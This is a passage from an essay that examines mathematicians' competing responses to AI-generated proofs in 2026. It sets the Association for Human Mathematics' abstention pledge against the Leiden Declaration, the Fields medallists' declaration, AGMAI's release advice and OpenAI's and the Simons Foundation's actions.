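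Some of these arguments are more persuasive than others. Nobody needs permission to solve an open problem, and mathematicians publish problems partly in the hope that somebody will solve them. The lawsuits have no bearing on the quality of the proofs. The AHM also described the manuscripts as "purporting" to contain solutions, which was fair for those nobody had checked but too sceptical for those with a complete formalised proof.

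The complaint about the advisers is stronger. The group's main request was clear, and OpenAI still published results from a private model. "Total disregard" goes too far, because the company partly met the group's other requests. But supporters of the pledge can reasonably take the episode as a warning, because the company gained standing from consulting respected mathematicians without having to do the main thing they asked.

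On 8 October this was the only statement on the association's statements page. It did not ask anybody to stop using ChatGPT.

The argument about independence supports the first commitment but little beyond it. If a university runs an openly available model on its own machines, the developer does not see the researchers' prompts, and the researchers owe it neither advice nor praise. They can ask the model for proofs, and even publish text it writes, without giving any company influence over their work. A mathematician who cared only about independence would have good reason to encourage this. The caucus gives up such models too, so its members need a different argument for refusing them.

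In its September announcement on Proofs and Prompts, the AHM anticipated the reply that corporate AI would "level the playing field" and make mathematics more democratic. It did not argue against this view, but urged people who held it to look around, talk to their colleagues and think again. Xiaolei Wu's reaction to the October release suggests a possible counter-argument. Wu had tried many times with ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, an infinite group, has a property called amenability. OpenAI's list now included the answer, and Wu guessed that those attempts had failed for lack of the newest model or enough tokens. If a company keeps its best model to itself, paying customers everywhere may be on equal terms with each other but still at a disadvantage to the company.

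### Complicity

The AHM also gives a moral reason that has little to do with mathematics. Citing the "grave societal, environmental, and economic impacts of the AI industry", it says that its members "strive not to be complicit". Its home page does not list the harms in detail. According to the IMA's Leiden press release, AI has suddenly drawn many areas of mathematics into concerns about warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage.

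The case for refusing depends on two premises, that the industry does serious harm and that a person who knowingly helps it shares some of the responsibility. A mathematician who writes hard algebra questions for an AI company can help the rest of its business without building its data centres or selling its software to an army. AI companies sell general-purpose models, and questions that improve a model's reasoning can also make it better at many other tasks. Publicity also helps the whole business, including the parts that the mathematician would never agree to work on.

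This argument can withstand the objection that the company will hire somebody else, which is a problem for the others. A person can refuse to take part in something wrong without believing that refusing will stop it. The weak point is the first premise. The association asserts that the harms are grave without giving figures or comparing them with the benefits, so its home page doesn't settle the question for a mathematician who is unsure about them.

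If the premises hold, they support turning down company work, paid or unpaid. They also seem to require more than the pledge does, since members outside the caucus may keep a subscription to a commercial model, which gives the company money every month. But complicity in the industry's harms is no reason to reject a text just because a model wrote it. Generating a paragraph with a small, freely available model on a departmental computer uses a little electricity and gives no money to an AI company. The argument also gives no reason for the pledge to single out AI companies, when banks, arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies employ mathematicians too. A member could answer that AI companies threaten mathematics itself, but that answer repeats the argument about independence.

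Harris also worries about how these companies affect the mathematicians who join them. In *News, rumors, gossip*, a post on his blog, he comments on slides by the mathematician Daniel Litt, who imagines that AI becomes far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls anyway. Litt presents this as a scenario to consider, not a prediction. Harris thinks the slides reflect Silicon Valley's "dim view of human aspirations" as well as its jargon. He calls this possibly the best argument for shaming mathematicians who are tempted to defect, "for the sake of their own ethical survival". If he is right, even a job doing harmless work at an AI company would be bad for the mathematician who took it. But a set of slides is weak evidence for this, and people can pick up the industry's way of talking without working for an AI company.

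### Students and junior researchers

The AHM believes that AI tools endanger both undergraduate and graduate education. Its supporters worry that students may learn less because they let a model do the work that would have taught them, and that they may have fewer chances to build a reputation because AI has already solved the problems within their reach.

In his contribution to the Proofs and Prompts collection, Henry Bradford worried most about the second loss. It takes years to become good enough to add to mathematical knowledge, and he feared that bright young people might no longer have a reason to make that effort. Wu's reaction shows how suddenly this can happen in a single field. Wu looked through the section on group theory and found "almost all the major open problems in my field", so a doctoral student who had chosen one of them that autumn would have had to start again.

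Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech who studies percolation (how random networks become connected), had reacted similarly in the summer. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu (2026) wrote that OpenAI's announcement of ten new results "ruined my morning". Chu was struck most by the price of about $200 per result, which is too little for any university to train or pay a young mathematician.

Bessis describes an experience which suggests that students will not automatically be able to make a living by turning the AI-written proofs into mathematics that people can understand. He announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that some young mathematician would one day write it up. He later realised that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive" to do so, because the credit was already taken. The October release contained hundreds of such claims.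 Unless departments start to reward explanation as much as discovery, a student would be taking a risk by spending a year explaining somebody else's theorem.

The two losses lead to different commitments. If the trouble is that students skip the hard part, they should write their own texts and, at least while they are learning, do their research without AI models. This holds even if AI companies behave perfectly. If the trouble is that AI solves problems people could have worked on, a student who avoids AI does not bring any of those problems back, and may publish fewer papers while others use every tool they can. It is more sensible to stop helping companies find and solve more problems, which is the first commitment.

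Neither loss gives established researchers a direct reason to avoid AI models. A professor with a permanent post has finished training, and solving a problem suited to students takes it away from them whether the professor works by hand or uses Claude. A promise to leave accessible problems to beginners would protect students better, but the pledge doesn't include one.

The same worry extends to the whole subject. In a report on an August meeting of leading mathematicians at OpenAI's offices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Litt as seeing a chance of a world where "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". If too few students learn to do mathematics, eventually nobody will be left to understand what the machines produce. The argument about students therefore matters even to someone who cares about understanding mathematics but not about anyone's career.

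Bradford concluded that mathematicians need to agree on a realistic way for a young scholar to become established. None of the three commitments provides one. The AHM has left that to its working groups, and on 22 October Actu Alt Plus still listed their proposals as something to watch for.

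## The case for shared rules without abstention

Peter Scholze already works much as the members of the AHM's AI-free caucus promise to. In a statement supporting the Leiden Declaration, which the University of Edinburgh published, he wrote that he ponders his mathematical ideas "without use of AI", just as he would not want AI to educate his children. He also avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. But the Leiden Declaration does not ask others to do the same. It states that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence", and it proposes standards for everyone, whichever choice they make.

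Many mathematicians who share the AHM's worries take this view. They set it out in the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, in a declaration by 25 Fields medallists on 11 September, and in the advice that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) gave to AI companies on 29 September.

### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration grew out of a workshop on mechanisation and mathematical research, held in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center of Leiden University in the Netherlands. According to Harris, 60 people from 10 countries attended, including philosophers and social scientists, and 16 of them then began drafting a text. The 11-page document took eight months. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden who took part, said in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that the group published only after reaching full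 consensus, and that the process "tested everyone's patience".

The drafters of the Leiden Declaration start from five values that they consider characteristic of mathematical research:

- Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also explain why a statement is true.
- Results have named authors, who take the credit and answer for mistakes.
- Anyone with the expertise can check an argument, without needing proprietary knowledge or equipment.
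- Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
- Research builds understanding and judgement in the people who do it, and they decide its direction themselves.

They argue that AI threatens all five, and that students and early-career mathematicians often suffer most. Models produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts growing pressure on referees. The drafters don't think formalised proofs solve this, because somebody still has to translate between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. Models also return ideas from published papers without citing them, and the drafters accuse developers of exploiting licences not written with AI in mind, or of violating copyright.

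An AI-found proof can still satisfy the value of open checking, since a reader who has the full proof doesn't need the model to check it. But Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, complained in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) that technology companies often keep key details of their methods private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

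The recommendations address individual mathematicians, their organisations, governments and companies. Sloman considers disclosing the use of AI in research, peer-reviewing every paper, and using public funding and legal resources to put universities on a more equal footing with companies to be among the most important. The drafters also want public investment in computing and ask companies to meet the standards of academic research, including citing the work they build on. The Lorentz Center explains that mathematicians who use AI remain responsible for whether their work is correct and original.

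Ochigame thought that disclosure might be the easiest recommendation to put into practice. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. He opens with an example, reporting that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples, search for legal precedents, recall words whose definitions he knew, and help with the bibliography, and that people wrote all of the text. The AHM's pledge does not require such disclosure.

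Disclosure helps less with attribution. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, expects AI-generated proofs to increase faster than human ones, diluting credit for human work, and does not see how any of the recommendations would prevent this. The objection is a good one, because a note that a model helped with a proof warns the reader but doesn't identify the mathematicians whose ideas the model drew on. Asking authors and companies to search the literature would help more, although even a careful search can miss the source of an idea.

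More than 130 people had signed the declaration when it came out on 2 June, and more than 2,100 had signed by 11 June. The International Mathematical Union (IMU) also endorsed it, though its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The 11 June count is about twice the AHM's membership in October, but signing the declaration is easier than joining the AHM, because signatories support a set of recommendations and AHM members give up certain kinds of work.

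### The Fields medallists' declaration

The 25 medallists wrote their declaration in about a week, while OpenAI was announcing its Navier–Stokes proof. They decided that the matter was too urgent for the kind of consultation that had gone into the Leiden text. Tao (2026) regretted the lack of consultation in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a blog post that contains the whole declaration.

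The medallists object to AI companies treating open problems as a benchmark. In their account, solving a famous problem mattered mainly as a sign of understanding. Until recently, anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a company trains a model to find solutions as fast as possible, it may get solutions without that understanding. The medallists fear that rapidly settling which statements are true could ruin "fertile ground" rather than help new ideas grow.

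Timothy Gowers, a medallist who did not sign, gives a good example of how somebody can learn from an unsolved problem without solving it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying at about the age of 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with the claim that two cubes never add up to a cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, and then 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant sequence, and that the constant is n! (n × (n−1) × … × 1). This brought him no closer to a proof, but he learned a lot from the attempt.

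The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work. They do not reject AI, which they think could enhance and accelerate genuine study.

The declaration is vague about what AI companies should do. It ends by stating that mathematicians, AI companies and society must urgently address the issues it raises, but it contains no disclosure rule, no limit on which problems a company may test and no deadline. OpenAI could agree with every sentence without changing its practices.

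The lack of detail may have made the text easier to sign. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports over 7,000 signatures a week after publication. Hairer, one of the 25, put the number at nearly 8,000 four days later, almost eight times the AHM's membership in October.

One of the two responses came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, even though it runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He argued that a "village" of mathematicians could likewise interpret an AI system's output.

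This argument works against the view that one person must be able to understand a whole proof, but it is weaker against the medallists' complaint about speed. The people who classified the finite simple groups spent decades on the work and became experts as they did it, so a community that understood the proof existed by the time it was finished. When a company publishes a proof that took a model a few hours, that community has to form afterwards, and its members need a reason to spend their time on somebody else's result.

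### The Advisory Group

The medallists' text did lead to something more specific, the Advisory Group. AGMAI explains on its website that OpenAI first proposed an external advisory board, and that the mathematicians it approached decided, in agreement with the company, to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. The nine members are:

- François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris)
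- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study and Gran Sasso Science Institute)
- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London)
- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford)
- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

Tillmann is also vice president of the IMU and publicly endorsed the Leiden Declaration. Hairer was among the first 25 signatories of the medallists' text, which Gowers had declined to sign, so the group's members do not all share the same position.

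AGMAI's members announced the group on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They offer advice to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. They publish their recommendations but have no power over what a company does with them. On the same day, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the solutions.

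Hairer thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' poor scholarship if they refused to tell the companies how to improve it when asked. He also warned that a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Since he had signed a declaration demanding that the companies address these issues, he felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to them. He accepted that the companies could ignore the group or use its words for publicity.

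Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards "if they had been interested in the slightest", and suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves.

The group asked the profession for its views and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its advice, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), based on the answers supported by a "clear plurality" of respondents, though not necessarily a majority. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, then explains what a company should do with results it already has.

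If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result and takes responsibility for it, the normal customs apply. That person should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should:

- search the literature and cite whoever first had the ideas, even if the model rediscovered them independently
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements
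- deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of later changes
- publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

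The last item matters because a list of successes alone doesn't show how reliable a model is. A model that solved 100 of the 200 problems it tried would be far more reliable than one that solved 100 of 20,000.

The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding their results. It recommends that existing non-profit institutions decide who receives the money, so that the companies can't steer that work. In a short Spanish review, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) mentions grants and conferences as examples. Alonso also describes the group's call for fair access to the technology, meant to prevent a hierarchy between those who have the best models and those who don't.

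The mathematician Matteo Capucci especially welcomed this part. In his summary, the companies would help mathematics more if they "just gave equitable access to frontier models to all mathematicians" (Capucci, 2026). The group's aim here differs from that of the AHM's caucus, whose members would have no research use for such access.

### The AHM's account of the advice

In its statement of 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics relied on AGMAI's advice to condemn OpenAI. It wrote that AGMAI had opened by saying that AI companies "should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models". The paraphrase is accurate. AGMAI's word was "proprietary", which on its own would also cover models that anyone can pay to use, but its first sentence specifies models "that remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community".

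The AHM went too far in calling this request the "central premise" of the group's position. It is the group's clearest demand, but the detailed recommendations are based on the assumption that companies will keep testing problems in private whatever anyone asks. One of the group's main principles is that a company with significant results should release them responsibly "as soon as possible". OpenAI did at least part of what the group wanted when it published its manuscripts a week later.

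It did not follow all the instructions. Most of the prompts stayed private, and it published the manuscripts on GitHub, which records changes but is not a scholarly repository.

Whether OpenAI ignored the opening request depends on whether it kept testing problems after 29 September. It had reported more than 100 solutions on 21 September, and the October release covered 372 problems. Some of the extra results may date from after the request, but OpenAI may also have counted only the most important problems in September, so the two figures do not settle the question.

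The AHM also accused OpenAI of having "claimed to derive its legitimacy" from the group. OpenAI had described the group as independent and said it was working with the group to "guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". That is a weaker claim, though OpenAI was still relying to some extent on the members' standing, as Hairer had predicted.

### Terence Tao's position

Terence Tao supports the Leiden Declaration, signed the medallists' declaration and published the AHM's October statement on his blog. He also uses AI and has worked with the companies that make it. An event page OpenAI (2026) posted in March lists him as a speaker alongside the company's chief research officer, and he appeared in one of its promotional videos. Both would be hard to reconcile with the AHM's first commitment, which rules out giving companies publicity.

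Tao had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years. On 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he looked back at "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings in a comment on his blog that Howlett quotes. He wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

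Tao criticises the companies' aims but does not conclude that mathematicians should stop using their tools. Consistent with this view, he uses AI for small everyday tasks. He had it convert the Advisory Group's announcement for his blog, and later the AHM's statement, and told readers each time. His practice roughly matches what the Leiden drafters ask for, which is that a person decides how to use AI and is open about it.

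Tao's collaborations with AI companies, however, made him ineligible to sign a letter he supported. Green (2026) announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. In it, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the society, as Tao is, warned its president about the speed of AI development. Green was aware that people often dismiss such warnings as hype from the companies or an attempt to protect their interests, and signatories without industry ties are less open to that suspicion. This is an argument for the AHM's first commitment whether or not AI is good for mathematics.

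### Rules for everyone or promises by some

A journal that requires authors to disclose AI use can apply the rule to everyone who submits a paper, including people who would never join the AHM. The pledge binds only the mathematicians who have made it, and they probably needed a rule least.

Rules can also protect people in ways that abstention cannot. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) proposes nine principles, including that unpublished research "must be protected by default" and that nobody may exploit privileged access to other people's research information. If AI companies had to follow these principles, a mathematician in Buckmaster's position could put drafts into a coding tool without wondering where they might end up. A caucus member avoids that risk by not using the tool, but a co-author could still upload their joint draft.

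Alfes and colleagues also warn that blanket bans will not permanently stop the spread of AI and may push its use "into opaque settings". This is a strong argument against a journal that forbids AI, because its contributors would have a reason to hide their use of it. The argument has less force against the AHM, which does not ban non-members from using AI. The association still faces a smaller risk, because a member who publicly swears off AI and then uses it has more reason to hide it than a colleague who promised nothing.

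Some supporters of common rules also want to work with AI companies. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends "sustained partnerships" between universities, industry and government agencies, guided by mathematicians and centred on people, especially trainees. It also urges universities to change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. It suggests that departments can start now with hiring and review. An AHM member could support the proposals on hiring, but would break the first commitment by joining most partnerships with an AI company.

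The AHM does not reject common rules. It states on its home page that "both individual action and large-scale coordination are needed", and its working groups are meant to propose policies for journals and departments. But a member's promise takes effect on the day it is made, and the AHM would probably tell people who want rules alone that rules arrive too late. More than a year after the Leiden workshop of September 2025, Kretschmer was still urging journals and conferences to require disclosure, and OpenAI had meanwhile published hundreds of results.

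Rules can be written quickly, but getting someone to adopt them causes delay. The medallists needed a week to write theirs, and the Advisory Group published detailed advice eight days after its announcement. Journals can require disclosure from their authors, but that requirement doesn't reach a company that publishes on its own website. Rules for companies have to come from governments, contracts or the companies' own choice. The AHM's October statement is in effect a complaint that relying on the companies' own choice has failed.

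A mathematician can therefore make the AHM's promises and still campaign for the Leiden recommendations. The two approaches conflict mainly over whether to advise and partner with the companies, and whether wider access to their best models would be good.

None of the four texts can compel anyone to act. The pledge is the only one that asks for nothing beyond what its signatories can do themselves:

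| Text | What it asks | Of whom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Disclosure of AI use, proper attribution, peer review, public funding and computing | Mathematicians, their organisations, governments and companies | Recommendations with the IMU's endorsement, binding only where an institution adopts them |
| Fields medallists' declaration | Urgent attention to the conflict between the companies' goals and those of mathematics | Mathematicians, AI companies and society | The signatories' reputation, with no specific rules |
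| AGMAI's advice | An end to tests of advanced problems on private models, and standards and funding for any results released | AI companies | Published advice that a company is free to ignore |
| Association for Human Mathematics' pledge | No work with AI companies, no AI-generated mathematical texts and, optionally, no AI in research | Its own members | A public promise, with no stated checks or penalties |

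## The case for using AI and working with its makers

Much of the published criticism of protesting mathematicians is about the Fields medallists' declaration, not the AHM. Two economists, a computational biologist and several mathematicians replied to the declaration within a week, when the AHM was only days old. Others wrote about the mood of the profession. Their arguments still matter to anyone deciding whether to take the AHM's pledge, but most apply to only part of it. Members outside the caucus can use ChatGPT in their research every day, so the usefulness of AI models is an objection only to the third commitment. The case for working with AI companies is an objection to the first commitment, which every member makes.

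### What a theorem is worth

András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he too fears for his job, but he thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research. In his view, mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He sees the goal as enlarging public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people or AI models make the discoveries.

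Juhász adds that people developed large parts of pure mathematics because they found them beautiful and challenging, and that many of the results later turned out to be useful. Some sceptics distinguish problems with urgent applications from the rest of mathematics. In *Care for a little more AI?*, the Fields medallist Duminil-Copin (2026) calls it absurd to deny that AI will help with problems that have direct and urgent applications, but questions whether mathematics needs a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs. But if nobody can predict which theorems will be useful, it is hard to say which areas should welcome AI. Duminil-Copin could reply that a theorem with no use for the next fifty years can wait for a person to prove it.

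Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further than Juhász. In his response to the medallists on Proofs and Prompts, he describes understanding as "in some sense, a luxury", since the natural world is full of things that people do not fully understand. He compares famous open problems to finding longitude, which once attracted enormous effort and large rewards. Satellite navigation now lets people with no expertise find their longitude, and nobody misses the difficulty.

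The comparison holds for results that people want to use. A programmer can run a faster algorithm without following the proof that it is faster. But satellite navigation works because engineers understand it, even if drivers do not. The AHM is worried about mathematics that even specialists do not understand.

The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its October statement that mathematicians have their own vision of progress, informed by history and by the needs of each field. This is a good reply to anyone who measures progress by counting theorems, but it doesn't show that an unexplained theorem is worthless. A counterexample at least lets people stop trying to prove a false statement.

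Gowers objected to the idea that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want understanding and value problems because solving them leads to it. He declined to say that a large share of mathematicians, himself included, had the wrong temperament. The AHM is open to the same objection because its October statement calls for a science that "centers human understanding".

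Still, a taste for solving problems is no reason to welcome AI, because the people who most enjoy solving them have the most to lose when a model does it first. Gowers has had a similar experience with his own research. His group in Cambridge studied how people find proofs, to teach computers to do the same. Language models then learned to prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for its work.

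### What AI lets a mathematician attempt

Individual researchers can point to more immediate benefits. Idrissi had years of notes on ideas that looked interesting but could wait, and he has finally begun to work on them with the help of AI models. The models still need a lot of supervision. He warns that their errors are not independent, so agreement between several models proves little.

AI models can also help people work outside their own field. Duminil-Copin says they have encyclopedic knowledge of his field and neighbouring ones. A geometer who needs a fact from probability theory can ask a model whether anyone has proved it, instead of spending weeks searching unfamiliar literature or giving up.

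In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being around 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The overall gain is smaller because AI speeds up only some of the steps. If a share s of the work shrinks to almost nothing, productivity rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − s), so a 50% gain means that s is about one third. The rest of the work, such as thinking of theorems and reorganising an argument until it is clear, takes about as long as before.

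This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that a mathematician can use AI heavily and still do most of the work. dynomight also accepts that doing mathematics has to include understanding it, which limits how fast anyone can go. But dynomight thinks people could still go a lot faster if they changed their whole way of working instead of automating parts of the old one.

The Association for Human Mathematics would answer that some of the hours a model saves may be ones in which the mathematician would have learned something. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) makes such losses look bearable by comparing them to one of his own. He used to go to the university library for one article and come across something better on the same shelf. Online search ended that, and he has not been to a library for decades. But a student who finds an article online still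 has to read it, whereas one who asks a model for a proof may skip the equivalent work.

Proving theorems may not be the most valuable use of AI in mathematics. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) argues that the success of AI theorem provers has obscured a broader vision of what AI can do for the field. Avigad, who teaches mathematics and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, is optimistic about mathematicians engaging with AI, although he acknowledges that the future feels dangerously uncertain to students. He published the essay the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, so it does not reflect his reaction to that news.

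The AHM's caucus gives up all these benefits, and its members have to believe that what they learn by working unaided is worth more.

### Old habits and self-interest

Some critics accuse mathematicians of valuing understanding only once machines began to prove results before them. In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026), a professor in Düsseldorf, calls the picture of a profession devoted to shared understanding, personal growth and beauty a "feel-good fairy-tale". Zibrowius says that mathematicians have always most valued being the first to prove something, followed by finding a nicer proof of a known result, and then by explaining a known proof beautifully. On this view, AI companies took the existing culture of mathematics to its extreme rather than hijacking it.

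Others made the same complaint about the medallists. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists that AI companies do not put insight first, but says the mathematical community has not either, because it has failed to nurture its students and their ideas. Proofs and Prompts published Nguyen's essay beside one by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, who points out that departments count papers and citations and judge postdocs by their publication lists. He finds it strange to blame machines for producing output efficiently after spending decades building institutions that reward it.

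This criticism of the profession is fair, but it is a weak argument against the pledge, because anyone who disliked the race to be first has more reason to dislike a faster one. Doğan himself agrees that mathematics is about understanding, and he complains that the medallists missed a chance to push for better rewards. The AHM has at least set up working groups on hiring and journals, where such a change would have to begin.

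The accusation of self-interest is more awkward, because the AHM's founding announcement on Proofs and Prompts named the protection of mathematics "and its practitioners" as the main goal. If AI produces knowledge that benefits everyone, a small profession's wish to keep its work unchanged is a poor reason to slow AI down. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, applied this reasoning to himself. He finds it disturbing that fewer economists may one day carry economic ways of thinking in their heads, and admits that much of his own status depends on them. He still expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits, most of which current economists cannot foresee.

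In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof (2026) and his MIT colleague Slava Gerovitch separate AI's effect on mathematical knowledge from its effect on mathematicians. They find rapid advances in AI "thrilling" for the growth of that knowledge, then ask whether there will be enough jobs and how departments should train and evaluate people.

The AHM says on its home page that students are losing opportunities to gain deep understanding. It does not mention jobs or pay there. The loss of understanding would also affect people outside the profession. The public has good reason to want some people who can tell whether a theorem applies to a particular bridge or encryption system, even though it has little reason to care whether mathematicians keep their prestige.

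### Taking part instead of standing aside

Cowen also disputed the medallists' claim that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology. He expected it to depend more on how well mathematicians adapt. Nothing prevents them from giving status, pay and promotions to people who explain a theorem that an AI model has already proved. He suggested that they could also lead in using AI to produce and teach understanding. He found it "oddly early" to complain after a week or two.

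In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) likewise puts much of the responsibility on universities. He assumes that AI systems will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. He thinks human understanding could then stall because of how academic institutions work, and that this is plausibly the default if they do not adapt. But he also thinks human understanding could deepen, even as producing interesting mathematics depends on it less.

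In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to the question of what will happen to mathematics because it puts mathematicians in the role of spectators. He thinks they should instead ask what they want to make happen.

These arguments are against passivity, but the AHM isn't passive. It claims on its home page that mathematicians have an obligation to act, and refusing to work with a company is a decision about what one wants to happen. A department can also reward good explanations without consulting OpenAI. To use these arguments against the first commitment, a critic needs to show that mathematicians who work with AI companies can change what the companies do.

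Cowen and Doğan would both advise against expecting too much of the AI companies. Cowen fully expects them to "act like companies", and Doğan responds "Well, of course" to the point that their aims differ from those of mathematicians. If they are right, a company will take advice when it is easy to follow or good for its reputation, and resist it when it would slow the company down. OpenAI's conduct in October fits that prediction rather well.

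### OpenAI's answer

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, in analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. In the accompanying text, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company said it was still changing its release process in response to feedback from academics. It said the manuscripts were best understood as "a form of raw research data", which people still had to convert into scientific understanding.

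To help with this, OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to work through the new results. The shepherds recommended three different release strategies. This was a considerable change from 6 October, when the company published 722 manuscripts at once. The company also conceded part of what the AHM and the medallists had been saying, because calling its proofs raw data implies that publishing them does not complete the job.

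OpenAI did not grant the Advisory Group's main request, which was to stop tests on private models. OpenAI dates its proof in analysis to 18 October, almost three weeks after the request. If the model was still private then, as the one behind the earlier release had been, the company was doing what the group had asked it not to do. Mathematicians who advised OpenAI seem to have changed how it publishes, but not how it chooses and works on problems.

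OpenAI has also offered mathematicians its products. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it promised 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions free access to its frontier models, saying that the benefits of such AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies" and well-resourced laboratories. According to its *Science* news page, OpenAI expanded the programme to 200,000 researchers worldwide on 16 November.

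This partly provides the fair access that the Advisory Group wanted, and it answers the complaint that only rich departments can afford the best tools. The company can still try open problems on a better model first, so the disadvantage that Xiaolei Wu suspected after the October release remains. Free access is also a common way to win customers, since researchers who build their work around a product may find it hard to give up when the offer ends.

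### The Simons Foundation programme

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million set of initiatives to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are backing the programme with the foundation, and OpenAI has pledged $5 million. The programme will fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. The $15 million combines funding with other resources, so it may not all be cash.

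A $15 million programme at the Simons Foundation closely resembles the funding that the Advisory Group had recommended sixteen days earlier. The partners may already have been planning it, since few foundations arrange that much money in two weeks, but critics who think the companies never listen still have to explain the resemblance.

The sum is large for mathematics, though small for an AI company. OpenAI's share is of the same order as the several million dollars it spent on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof. Spread over the 372 problems in the October release, the full $15 million would come to about $40,000 per problem, enough to pay a postdoc to work on each for several months. That is at least 40 times the estimated cost of producing an average result. But the programme is not limited to that release, and the companies have kept announcing results.

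Actu Alt Plus interpreted OpenAI's part in the programme as a bet that money would help it in its conflict with the AHM, and plans to watch how many researchers join. The programme is harder for AHM members to judge than an ordinary grant, because OpenAI gets technical labour if the money pays a mathematician to check its own manuscripts, even though the foundation writes the cheque. A member could reasonably accept a Simons grant to write a textbook and decline one to referee the October release.

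Tasmin Chu, a Caltech student, doubts that the underlying arrangement can last. Chu wrote *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* (2026) in response to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language is more than 250,000 pages long. At ten pages an hour, which is fast for a proof, one person would need over 12 years of full-time work to read it.

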